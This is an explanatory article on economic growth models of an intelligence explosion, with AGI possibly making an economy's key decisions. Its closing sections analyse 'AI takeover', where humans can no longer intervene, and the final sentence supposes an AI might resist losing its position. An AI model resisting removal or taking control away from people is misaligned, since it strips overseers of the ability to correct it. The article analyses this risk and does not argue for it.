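# Economic models of an intelligence explosion with AGI as the economy's decision-maker

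## What an intelligence explosion means in a growth model

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI at an accelerating rate. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from earlier work, in which years of AI progress happen within months. Economists study this with growth models, small systems of equations that relate an economy's output to its workers, machines and knowledge. They ask what happens to output once artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning an AI system that can do essentially all economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Several economists use "transformative AI" to mean nearly the same thing. A few also model the AI as deciding what the economy produces and where it invests.

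The idea of an intelligence explosion predates these models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people would ever need to make, and he thought it more likely than not that it would be built in the twentieth century.

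Good's argument gives the direction of change but not its speed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that it also has an unstated step, which is that the process must repeat, with a first AI creating a second and the second creating a third. Repetition alone doesn't guarantee that capability grows without limit. If the first new machine adds one unit of capability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, every machine improves on its predecessor but the total gain never reaches two units. If each machine instead adds twice as much as the last one did, capability does grow without limit, though how quickly depends on how long each round takes. Whether Good's loop levels off or produces an explosion therefore depends on quantities like these, and a growth model is one way to put numbers on them.

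### Production, research and decisions

Good had one kind of work in mind, the design of machines. An AI that can do whatever people do could also make the goods and run the firm, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these roles. A thought experiment in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) separates them. A battery company replaces its inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery designs, its workers with robots, and finally its chief executive with a superintelligent program that runs the business. Each replacement is good for profit, but their effects differ. The robots raise the number of batteries the firm can make, and the design algorithm expands what the firm knows how to make. The program that replaces the chief executive decides how many robots to buy, how much to spend on new designs and what the company is trying to achieve.

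Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of economic models, treat production and research separately for this reason. Machines that do all the production can replicate themselves, and machines that do the research can improve themselves. Either can happen without the other, and the effects on growth differ. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add the role of the decision-maker. They use "AI takeover" to mean a state in which AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer intervene, whether people ceded those decisions for efficiency or lost them in a conflict.

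Much of the disagreement between models arises from which of these roles they assign to AI. Ord, like Li and colleagues, assigns it research and leaves the rest of the economy out of the equations. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assign it production in one model and both production and research in another. Growiec and Prettner assign it every role. In their most favourable scenario, a benevolent AI runs a fully automated economy to maximise people's long-run welfare.

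The decision-making role is easy to overlook because many growth models have no decision-maker. The economist just assumes that a fixed share of output goes into new machines every year. This is a fair simplification for the past. In the first version of their survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) note that the share has been very roughly constant in developed countries for about a century. But if an AI chooses how much to invest, a model with a fixed share leaves out the very choice being studied. An AI that is more patient than households, or has other aims, might well invest a quite different share.

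### Why labour limits growth

A production function gives the output for any combination of inputs. In a bakery, the inputs are bakers and ovens and the output is loaves. For a whole country, economists usually group the inputs into labour, L, and capital, K, which covers machines, buildings and computers. They treat output as a single good, Y, and write Y = F(K, L). They normally assume that doubling both inputs doubles output, since a second earth with the same people and equipment would presumably produce as much as the first.

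Capital accumulates when people invest part of what they produce in equipment, as when the bakery spends some of its takings on another oven. The new oven bakes more bread, which pays for further ovens. Better technology, by contrast, gets more out of existing inputs. A better way of kneading gets more loaves from the same bakers and ovens, and once somebody has found it, every bakery can use it at the same time. The equations represent technology as a multiplier on an input, so if a new method doubles what each worker can do, output is what it would have been with twice the workers.

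How far ovens can make up for missing bakers depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers raise the relative quantity they buy by σ%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because people buy them in pairs whatever their relative price. At the other extreme, two inputs that do exactly the same job are perfect substitutes, and buyers choose only the cheaper one. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output and its owners collect a growing share of spending, whereas when σ is above 1, the plentiful input can keep raising output by itself.

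A standard formula, which keeps σ the same whatever the quantities, makes the difference concrete:

Y = (K^ρ + L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If labour is fixed at one unit and σ = ½, one unit of capital gives an output of 0.5, ten units give 0.91 and a thousand give 0.999. Output never reaches 1, however many ovens the bakery buys, because the number of bakers limits it. With σ = 2, a thousand units of capital give an output of about 1,064, and there is no ceiling. The borderline case, σ = 1, needs a separate formula, called Cobb-Douglas, in which output keeps rising with capital but ever more slowly. If capital earns about a third of income, as it has historically, a thousand times the capital yields ten times the output.

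Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 1 or below, which is why labour limits growth in a standard model. Investment can add ovens within a year, but not trained bakers. With a fixed workforce, each additional machine adds less output, until further investment alone adds almost none. Lasting growth in output per person then has to come from technology that makes each worker more productive. In the developed world, such technology has advanced at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

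For Growiec and Prettner, this is where AGI matters. Each person has only one brain, but factories can keep making computing hardware for as long as someone pays for it. If AI running on that hardware can do the bakers' work, with robots doing the physical tasks, then investment can multiply labour too.

### Slower than exponential, exponential, singular

Once the limiting input can grow along with output, the question is how strongly growth feeds on itself. Most authors start from one equation:

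dA/dt = kA^q

Here A is the quantity that grows, such as the level of technology or the capability of an AI system, dA/dt is its increase per unit of time, and k is a constant. The exponent q measures the feedback. (Ord calls it r, but Li and colleagues use r for something else.) At q = 1 the increase is proportional to the level already reached, as with money at compound interest, so growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. A quantity growing at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, and one growing at 30% a year doubles about every 2.6 years.

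When q is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so growth is slower than exponential. When q is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows these doubling times for five values of q, with k set so that the first doubling always takes a year.

| q | Length of successive doublings (years) | Time to grow about a thousandfold (ten doublings) | Time to infinity |
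|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | 1,023 years | never |
| ½ (quadratic) | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 … | 75 years | never |
| 1 (exponential) | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 10 years | never |
| 1½ (singular) | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 … | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 (singular) | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 … | just under 2 years | 2 years |

In the bottom row, the doublings take one year, half a year, a quarter and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into two years. A therefore passes every finite level within two years, and its graph approaches a vertical line at the two-year mark, which is where the word "singular" comes from. The same happens for any q above 1, but later if q is below 2 and sooner if it is above 2. Trammell and Korinek call this a Type II growth explosion. In their Type I, the growth rate rises without bound but the level stays finite at every date. The power-law equation above does not allow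 this case.

A small difference in q has little effect on growth at first but a very large effect later. With q = 1.01, the singularity is about 145 years away, and a thousandfold rise takes 9.7 years, compared with 10 under plain exponential growth. Even with good data, the two would be hard to tell apart during the first few doublings. If q could have taken any value, steady exponential growth is a special case, which economists call a knife-edge, because it requires q to be exactly 1.

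### The infinity, and what counts as explosive

Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects AI capability or output to become infinite, and Growiec and Prettner call the strict singularity physically impossible. They treat the vertical line as a date by which the model must have stopped applying, because something it leaves out has become dominant. Ord compares this with exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process very well before some limit bends it into an S-curve. A singular model can be useful in the same way. It may fit for only a short time but still cover a very large range of capability, since so much of the growth happens just before the singularity.

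In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues observe that a month before that date the population remains finite. The curve had a reasonable basis in the past, because for most of history more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so labour multiplied along with output. According to Ord, the economist Michael Kremer found that over the very long run growth rates had been roughly proportional to the size of the population. Erdil and Besiroglu report the researcher Tom Davidson's view that this acceleration lasted until the demographic transition of around 1900, when rising incomes stopped bringing larger families, a change the curve did not account for. Davidson argues that AI could bring explosive growth because machines able to replace workers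 would restore the link between output and labour, but another change that the model leaves out could undermine this forecast too.

Economists define "explosive growth" by its speed, because infinity is not a usable benchmark. The usual threshold is 30% annual growth in world output, about ten times today's rate. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition requires the world's inflation-adjusted output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries from disasters. Ten years of growth at 3% would make the world about a third richer, while ten years at 30% would make it almost fourteen times as rich. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth by the end of the century. They warn against much confidence in this estimate, because it applies economic models well outside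 the conditions in which they have been tested.

The benchmark is a threshold for the growth rate, while the exponent q describes how that rate changes, so q alone does not determine whether an economy meets the benchmark. An economy that grew at a steady 30% for decades would count as explosive although its growth is only exponential. One that began at 3% with q = 1.1 would be on a singular path but would take about 300 years to reach 30%. The benchmark also covers everything the world produces, including food, buildings and transport, whereas A in the equation may measure only the efficiency of AI software. A thousandfold gain in that efficiency could raise world output by far less than a thousandfold.

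## Automated production and growth through investment

Suppose machines can do all the work of producing goods, including building more machines, while technology does not improve. Investment is then the only source of growth. This case is a useful starting point because it requires no assumption about how fast AI can improve itself.

### Growth without new technology

Let each unit of capital produce *a* units of output a year. Owners invest a share *s* of that output in new capital, while a fraction *δ* of the existing capital wears out each year, which economists call depreciation. A capital stock K therefore gains saK a year and loses δK, so that

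growth rate = sa − δ

In the bakery with a fixed number of bakers, *a* falls as the number of ovens grows. If machines also do the bakers' work, twice as many machines bake twice as much bread. Then *a* stays constant and output grows as fast as capital. Economists call this an AK model because they usually write it as Y = AK.

Suppose the owners of a fully automated economy invest 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If a unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output a year, the economy grows at about 3%. If it yields a whole unit, growth is 20%. The lower figure is close to the world's present growth rate, so full automation doesn't have to speed up growth. But an automated economy can keep growing at 3% through investment alone, without better technology.

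Higher saving raises growth, but not to the 30% benchmark for explosive growth if *a* is one third. Investing half of output then gives growth of about 12%, and investing all of it gives 28%. Depreciation may also be much higher than 5%. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) uses rates from 2.6% a year for buildings to 31.5% for computers. At the computer rate, an economy that invests a quarter of its output grows only if each unit of capital produces more than 1.26 units of output a year. Part of the 31.5% reflects obsolescence, though, which would disappear if technology stood still.

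### From helping workers to replacing them

Machines may also be only imperfect substitutes for workers, which matters more for wages than for growth. The table applies the formula from the bakery example at four values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Capital rises from one unit to 1,000, while labour stays at one. The wage is the output that one more unit of labour would add, which is what competing firms would pay for it.

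| σ | Output multiplies by | Wage multiplies by | Labour's share of income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2 | 4 | 99.9% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | 10 | 67% |
| 2 | 266 | 16 | 3% |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 500 | 1 (no change) | 0.1% |

Trammell and Korinek classify outcomes for workers in much the same way. Wages may rise faster than output, at the same rate or more slowly, or they may fall. When σ is 2, wages rise sixteenfold, but workers' share of income drops from half to 3%. Because wages can rise while labour's share falls, the two need to be assessed separately.

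Investment alone sustains growth only in the bottom two rows. When σ is 1, growth fades until new investment just covers depreciation. When σ is 2, output per machine settles at about one unit, so growth approaches the 20% in the earlier example. Machines therefore don't have to be perfect substitutes for people for growth to last. Growiec and Prettner add that σ may have to exceed 1 by some margin, depending on the model's other parameters.

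In the revised version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek call it a robust result that fully automating production alone would dramatically raise growth and lower the labour share. The labour share does fall for almost any parameter values, but how much growth rises depends on *s*, *a* and *δ*, as the 3% case shows.

None of the rows has falling wages. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), one of the first formal treatments of the subject, the economist Robin Hanson showed how wages could fall. In his model, machines make people more productive in the jobs they keep and take over other jobs. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, so the productivity effect dominates and wages rise. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as the price of computers, because an employer will pay a person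 no more than the machine costs.

With parameter values that Hanson considered conservative, output grows 4.3% a year before machine intelligence spreads and roughly as fast as computing improves afterwards, about 40% a year. The faster growth comes partly from falling computer prices, which let the same spending buy more computers each year. Hanson took this progress as given because, as he explained in a 1998 mailing-list reply, models that explain technological progress can generate a wider range of growth rates, and economists agree less on how to build them.

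### Hardware and software

Hanson's model has machines first helping and later replacing people. Growiec and colleagues start from the physics of production to explain when that switch happens. Making anything, they argue, takes physical action and instructions for that action. An oven without a recipe bakes nothing, and neither does a recipe without an oven. They call the two inputs hardware, X, and software, S, and treat them as complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1:

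Y = F(X, S)

People and machines can both supply hardware, through muscles or machinery, and software, through brains or computer programs. They are substitutes within each input, because the same action or instruction has the same result whatever its source. The usual division of the economy into capital and labour hides this, because for most of history machines supplied action but only people supplied instructions.

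Growiec and colleagues then write the software input as

S = A(hN + ψχK)

Here A is technology, modeled as a library of instructions that people and computers can both use. The first term in the brackets is human thinking, with N people of average skill h. The second is digital software, where K is the capital stock, χ is the share of it made up of computing hardware, and ψ measures how well algorithms perform the tasks. Digital software grows with computing hardware because a program costs almost nothing to copy, so every available computer can run it, whereas human thinking grows only with population and education.

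If machines keep accumulating, people's contribution to both inputs becomes negligible and output approaches

Y ≈ K · F(1, Aψχ)

This is the AK model again, with F(1, Aψχ) in place of *a*. Suppose hardware and software combine as capital and labour did in the bakery example with σ = ½. Then *a* is 0.5, 0.91 or 0.999 with one, ten or a thousand units of software per unit of hardware. At a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5%, the economy grows at 7.5%, 18% or 20% a year. Better software speeds up growth, but only towards a ceiling, because software needs hardware to carry out its instructions.

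Long-run growth through investment alone requires full automation. A cognitive task may have one step that an algorithm can perform and another that needs a person. Even if computers are perfect substitutes for people in the first step, they are complements in the task as a whole, because somebody still has to do the second. Human thinking then limits the supply of software however many computers there are, and long-run growth again depends on technology that makes the remaining human work more productive. Growiec and Prettner include high-level decisions in that work if people keep making them.

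Growiec and colleagues applied the model to the United States from 1968 to 2019, dividing jobs into manual and cognitive parts and capital into physical equipment and digital software. They arrived at an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between hardware and software, and 0.36 between human thinking and digital software. The second figure means that computers raised demand for human thinking over this period rather than replacing it. Both numbers are rough. Growiec and colleagues chose them to make the model match average growth, labour's share of income and the pay gap between cognitive and manual work, and they had to assume that people in more manual jobs use equipment with less software in it.

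Full automation would require the elasticity to rise from 0.36 to above 1. A model with a constant elasticity can't show whether that will happen, and the data end before large language models came into wide use. Growiec and colleagues nevertheless make full automation their baseline, citing philosophical and economic arguments and surveys of AI researchers. Without full automation, they expect growth either to continue at roughly today's 2–3% or to slow gradually, depending on whether new ideas become harder to find.

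### Why 20–30% and not a singularity

In the baseline, Growiec and colleagues expect the economy to eventually grow as fast as computing hardware does. They put that rate at 20–30% a year, based on Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards more computing power for the same money. Output would then double every three or four years.

Growiec and colleagues don't expect growth to keep accelerating, because in their model technology improves only the instructions, not the hardware. A lorry that carries twice the load counts as two lorries' worth of hardware, which has to be built. Physical work needs energy, and thermodynamics limits how far engineers can reduce the amount. If hardware could become more efficient without limit, the shortage of compute would disappear and growth would be super-exponential. A new kind of hardware, perhaps quantum computers, could still accelerate growth once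 more if AI could run on it. They call that hypothetical stage a technological singularity.

The argument for a ceiling on growth is stronger than the argument for the specific number. Moore's Law is an observation about the past that they add to the model rather than derive from it. They also quote an estimate that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year from the 1980s, about twice the rate they project. Computing grew that fast while it was a small part of the economy and the rest of the economy paid for it, but in a fully automated economy, investment in new machines has to come out of what the existing machines produce. With depreciation at 5%, growth of 25% requires investment of 90% of output if *a* is one third, and 30% if *a* is one.

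*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, includes this financing in its equations. Output pays for compute, compute allows AI to automate more tasks, and automation raises output, which pays for more compute. Investors can also fund research to improve software or hardware, with hardware measured by how many calculations a dollar of equipment performs in a year. Better software improves every computer already running, while better hardware improves only computers bought afterwards, so it takes effect only as fast as investment replaces and enlarges the stock. Suppose purchases would normally add 30% to the stock of compute this year. If new chips become twice as efficient at the start of the year, the same spending adds 60%, so the total is 1.6 times its initial level. If software becomes twice as efficient instead, the total is 2.6 times its initial level.

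### An estimate from input–output tables

Growth rates in these models depend heavily on *a*, the output from a unit of capital. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tries to measure something close to *a* in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the American government's input–output tables for 2017, which list what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for instance, buys electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables give the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds official figures on how quickly capital wears out and how fully factories use it.

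Binder uses these figures to calculate the fastest possible growth of an economy that reinvests everything it makes, a quantity the mathematician John von Neumann studied. For example, suppose building a machine takes two tonnes of steel and half a year of another machine's time, and each tonne of steel takes a quarter of a year of machine time. A new machine then takes one year of machine time in total. If every existing machine works on steel or assembly, and the new ones start at the end of the year, the stock of machines doubles every year. Binder does this calculation for hundreds of products at once and allows for wear.

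Binder concludes that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. That is far above the 28% annual growth that an economy with *a* at one third could reach by reinvesting everything. One reason is that Binder's economy makes a different mix of goods. It produces machinery, materials, energy and factories, and almost nothing for consumers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that the rate could be higher still, because firms without employees need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll systems.

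The estimate holds up under several changes to its assumptions. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, growth hardly slows, because they make up a small part of total output. Allowing for construction time brings the doubling time to somewhat under two years. If owners reinvest only half of output, the doubling time is 20 months, and data from other rich countries give similar results. Binder leaves out new technology. *The Industrial Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, includes future technologies such as nanotechnology and suggests that physical labour could ultimately double in days or weeks.

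Binder measures physical output rather than gross domestic product (GDP), because the prices needed to add goods together would collapse once machines made everything. A yearly doubling of steel, robots and power stations is therefore not the same as 100% growth in world GDP.

Nor would the doubling begin at once. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models an automated sector that reinvests all it makes while the old economy also pays in a fixed share *i* of its output each year. If the sector grows at a continuous rate *g* and needs *v* units of capital for each unit of annual output, it matches the old economy after

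t = (1/g) · ln(1 + gv/i)

For a sector that doubles yearly, *g* is 0.69. If *v* is 3 and investment is 5% of the old economy's output a year, total output doubles after about five and a half years. If investment is 1%, doubling takes nearly eight years. In Binder's more detailed simulation, the first doubling also takes several years, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them.

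The weakest step is the premise that robots could do every physical job in those industries. The tables record the purchases of firms that employ people, so they contain no evidence on whether production could run without workers. Binder argues that controlling a robot is no harder than the hardest remote office work, and that machines under human remote control have done skilled work since the 1940s, from handling radioactive material to surgery. These examples make the premise plausible, but operators used remote control only where a person couldn't be present, and such work is a small part of industry.

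Binder's partial answer is that if one task in twenty still needs people, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, so output could grow twentyfold before labour became scarce again. That would allow a little over four yearly doublings, provided the displaced workers could learn the remaining task. In this respect, partial automation is less restrictive than the long-run equations suggest. It limits how large the economy can become without better technology, but the economy may grow very fast before reaching that limit.

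Binder's figure is also a maximum, which people may not choose to approach. A forum user who shared Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals little about how likely it is. In his article, Binder responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that countries and companies that consumed their output would fall behind rivals that reinvested it. The input–output data provide no evidence for or against this claim, which is about politics and strategy.

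### Wages when compute can do any job

In Binder's economy, machines supply the labour, so what people do hardly matters. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn in such an economy. In his model, AI can do every kind of work, but compute is scarce. A unit of work takes either one unit of human labour or an amount of compute that varies by task. Restrepo applies this even to jobs such as therapy, where people may value a human touch. He assumes that enough compute could make up for its absence, so replacing a therapist would be possible but expensive.

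He then divides work by whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, has to expand with the economy, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, which he suggests could include crafts and hospitality, can stay fixed while everything else grows. As compute becomes abundant, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

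AI would eventually take on even the tasks it does relatively less well, which the theory of comparative advantage suggests leaving to people. If people alone did some bottleneck task, its supply would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and its price would keep rising. Eventually it would be worth using compute for that task too.

When all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = a(Q + R)

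where Q is the economy's compute, R is the amount of compute that could reproduce everybody's labour, and *a* is now output per unit of compute. People simply count as extra compute. A worker whose job would otherwise take five units of compute earns 5*a*, because that is the output those five units can produce elsewhere. Since *a* settles at a constant, so do wages. People in supplementary jobs that remain with humans earn less than the compute cost of replacing them, since otherwise firms would use AI.

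Labour's share of income is R/(Q + R). It is a half when compute (Q) equals everyone's labour (R), 1% when there is 99 times as much compute, and it tends to zero as compute grows. The limit may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain, so today's computers equal between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. If replacing a person takes as much computation as a brain performs, compute has to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion people. That takes about two decades at one doubling a year, and 50 to 70 years at 25% annual growth. It would take less time if AI could do the same work with less computation than a brain, as it already can for some tasks.

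Although wages stop growing, Restrepo shows that total wages can't be lower than they were before AGI. He imagines a representative group of workers moving to a zone without AI and producing as people did before. They could earn their old wages there, so competing firms outside must pay them at least as much. The proof requires labour and compute to be the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to outbid the AI economy for them, and total wages could fall below their old level. Wages fall in Hanson's model but not in Restrepo's long run, because in Restrepo's model the value of a unit of compute, measured in goods, eventually stops falling.

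The guarantee covers workers as a group, but individuals can still lose. Wages change gradually if a shortage of compute limits automation, as firms automate one task after another. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, firms automate each task as soon as they learn how. In that case, when a worker loses the last task that only people could do, their pay drops suddenly to the cost of the compute needed to replace them.

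In Restrepo's model, the economy grows at the same rate as its compute, with no singularity. When AI also does scientific research, the economy grows at a fixed multiple of that rate. Restrepo notes that output could explode only if compute did. But he takes the growth of compute as given, and in the version with research he assumes it is steadily exponential, which rules out an explosion. If the economy instead invested output in compute, production without new technology would still grow only exponentially, at the rate sa − δ. Restrepo's result is therefore convincing for automated production, but it doesn't show what happens when the economy also reinvests the gains from research.

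Restrepo's conclusion that every bottleneck is automated also depends on compute growing without limit. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that people keep an essential physical job for good if replacing them in it would take more compute than can ever exist. Moravec's paradox is that movement and perception, which people find easy, are hard to program. The paper's logic is sound, but its condition is hard to meet if the limit on compute is high. Restrepo cites a possible long-run capacity of 10⁵⁴ operations a second. At that capacity, even if all eight billion people did the job, replacing each of them would have to take more than 10⁴⁴ operations a second, at least 10²⁶ times what a brain performs. The objection therefore matters only if compute stops growing at a far lower level.

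## Why human decisions would limit an automated economy

In Restrepo's model, people eventually give up all bottleneck work because compute becomes abundant enough to do it. But people may want to keep some work for other reasons, especially decisions about how to run firms, governments and armies. Growiec and Prettner argue that an economy in which people keep making these decisions can't grow explosively, however capable its machines are.

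Growiec and Prettner build on the point that a single essential task left to people can limit the output of an otherwise automated economy. They count managerial, political, military and other high-level decisions among the essential tasks, since a factory produces little unless somebody decides what it should make and whether to expand. When people make those decisions, their work complements everything the machines do, so a shortage of human decisions holds back the whole economy. Explosive growth therefore requires AI to make these decisions too.

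Growiec and Prettner assume that an economy without an AI takeover grows by 1.75% a year, based on historical data. With a takeover, they expect growth of 20–30% a year, and they also test rates from 5% to 40%. Over twenty years, growth of 1.75% makes an economy 41% larger, while growth of 25% makes it 87 times as large. Both rates are inputs to their calculations, so the gap between them is not evidence that human decisions would limit growth. The lower rate may also be too low, because they expect transformative AI to be useful in more tasks and so raise growth somewhat even without a takeover. Their simulations leave this effect out.

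### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate. Let D be the high-level deciding that people do, and let M be everything else that production needs, all of it automated. Both start at 1, and the deciders initially earn 5% of income. If the elasticity of substitution σ between the two is ½, output is

Y = 1 / (0.95/M + 0.05/D)

If D stays at 1 while M grows, 0.95/M shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/0.05, or 20 times its initial level. With σ = 2, the formula becomes Y = (0.95√M + 0.05√D)², and output grows without limit as M grows.

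| M | Output if σ = ½ | Deciders' share of income if σ = ½ | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 9.3 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% | 906 |
| without limit | approaches 20 | approaches 100% | without limit |

When σ is 2, human decisions are useful but dispensable. If people stopped making them at the start, output would fall by about 10%, whereas with σ = ½ it would fall to zero. If human decisions were the bottleneck, the people who made them would end up with almost all income, as the income column shows, and everyone else would have a strong reason to look for a substitute.

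The ceiling also takes time to slow growth. If M grows by 30% a year and σ is ½, output grows by 28% in the first year, 15% in the eleventh and 2% in the twenty-first. So an economy run by people could grow very fast for a decade or more before the shortage of decisions nearly stopped its growth.

How high the ceiling is depends heavily on σ. For any value below 1, output can reach at most

20^(σ/(1−σ))

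times its initial level. That is 20 when σ is ½, but 8,000 when σ is 0.75 and about 500 billion when σ is 0.9. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion requires only that σ be below 1. For the limit to matter in practice, σ has to be well below 1. The estimate of 0.36 that Growiec and colleagues obtained for human thinking and digital software would put the ceiling at about 5. But it covers all cognitive work, of which high-level decisions are a small part, so it is weak evidence about those decisions.

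### Deciding less, with better tools

People might keep control while making fewer decisions. A board that now approves every new factory could instead approve an investment plan once a year and leave the rest to AI. In the example, this reduces the 5% weight on human decisions. A weight of 1% puts the ceiling at 100 times initial output, and a weight of 0.1% puts it at 1,000 times. If the weight halves every time M doubles, output has no ceiling and grows almost in proportion to M, although people still make some of the decisions and σ is still ½.

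*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows how something similar can happen in a full growth model. As data and capital accumulate, machines take over more tasks, and labour's role shrinks almost to nothing. Output can then become infinite at a finite date, even if capital and labour are complements at every level of automation before then.

Growiec and Prettner's equations rule this out by assumption, because the way human thinking and digital software combine never changes. *GATE* has a similar limitation. According to its documentation, a single constant parameter is too simple for a relationship between human and AI labour that probably changes over time. The objection is serious for the claim that any human decision-making prevents explosive growth, but less so for the claim that growth requires a takeover. If people's share of the decisions shrinks towards zero, the AI may already be making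 the most important ones. The outcome depends on whether the few decisions people keep are the ones that matter most.

People might be able to keep setting the economy's goals without limiting its growth. Setting goals may take little time compared with running operations, and the same goal can serve an economy of any size. In Restrepo's terms, approving individual factories is probably bottleneck work if people insist on doing it, whereas choosing the economy's goals may be supplementary work, which need not grow with the economy.

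The formal model does not distinguish setting goals from making other decisions. It treats all human thinking as one quantity that has to keep up with the machines. However, people may not be able to set goals once and leave them alone. Growiec and Prettner expect people to discover mistakes in the goals they have given an AI, particularly if it changes living conditions quickly. People would then have to revise the goals more often as growth sped up, and goal-setting would begin to resemble the other decisions.

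The model also allows better technology to make each decider more productive. In the hardware–software equations, technology multiplies human thinking just as it multiplies digital software, so if D doubles in the example, the ceiling doubles too. With human deciders, the economy then grows in the long run at the same rate as this technology, which Growiec and Prettner set at the historical rate. If AI helped people discover new methods faster, an economy under human direction could also grow faster.

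*Industry 4.0?* (Growiec, 2023) derives a case of this kind, in which the economy grows exponentially even with partial automation and a constant population. This happens if existing knowledge helps researchers enough in finding new ideas that technology and research equipment can sustain each other's growth. The equations don't imply a particular growth rate, such as 1.75%. They assume that people's skills and the division of people and machines between production and research stay constant, so they exclude gains from training people to decide better or moving displaced workers into decision-making. Adding decision-makers would help more with assessing loans, where output can rise in proportion to the number of loan officers, than with producing government budgets, where having more ministers doesn't raise output in the same way.

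Growiec and Prettner also cite a result that weakens their own conclusion. Fully automating either production or research is enough to produce explosive growth. An AI that controlled all research could therefore produce it while people still ran firms and governments, because new technology would keep multiplying what those people could do. Taken literally, this means a minister with good enough software could direct an economy of any size. At some point, though, the software would make the decisions and the minister would only approve them, a change the equations cannot represent.

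### Why people would hand decisions over

Growiec and Prettner give two economic reasons why people would let AI decide. First, a firm that delegates decisions to a capable AI can cut costs, raise productivity and gain market share. Second, managers who would prefer to keep some discretion may have to give it up because their competitors already have.

In the worked example, this pressure is weak early on, when people are deciding what to delegate, and becomes overwhelming later. Suppose σ is ½ and two firms have the same machines. One keeps human decision-makers, so its D stays at 1, while the other uses AI, so its D grows in proportion to M. When M has doubled, the second firm produces only 5% more than the first, and customers or owners who value human judgement might accept the difference. When M has grown tenfold, the second firm produces 45% more, and after a thousandfold increase it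 produces about 51 times as much.

According to Growiec and Prettner, armies may face the strongest pressure to hand decisions to AI, which they already use to identify targets and steer drones. Growiec and Prettner also doubt that people could leave a large opportunity for growth unused for long, because somebody would eventually take it.

A law that applied to every firm could remove the disadvantage of keeping human decision-makers. *GATE* mentions judges and lawyers as occupations that regulation might reserve for people. Erdil and Besiroglu include regulation among the forces that could prevent a tenfold increase in growth. Growiec and Prettner argue that one country's restraint achieves little if others don't cooperate. This is plausible for armies, where falling behind can be fatal, but less certain for courts and parliaments, since a country can grow more slowly than its neighbours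 and still keep its institutions. None of these models addresses the political question of how much slower growth a country could tolerate.

Competition also gives firms less reason to surrender control than Growiec and Prettner suggest. It rewards quick and accurate decisions, which owners can get by letting an AI run the company while keeping the right to replace it. They lose hardly any output by keeping that right unless they use it. The shortage of human decisions can therefore explain why people would delegate, but a takeover in Growiec and Prettner's sense also requires that people can no longer intervene.

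### Whether people could take decisions back

Growiec and Prettner expect the handover of decisions to AI to be irreversible because AI's capabilities would grow much faster than people's. If AI improved by 30% a year and human thinking, with the help of better technology, by 1.75%, the ratio of AI's capabilities to people's would grow by a factor of about 134 in twenty years. People would become less and less able to do the AI's work, or even check it.

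The loss of output from returning decisions to people would also grow with M. In the example, the economy would lose about 5% of its output if people took over again when M had doubled, and 98% if they did so when M had grown a thousandfold. By then, people might also be unable to run the economy. Growiec and Prettner imagine factories and computers that the AI designed for its own use, based on technology that nobody understands. If the AI stopped working, people would have to rebuild what they could with their own labour and might fall back to a primitive level of technology. An AI might also resist losing its position, depending on its goals.

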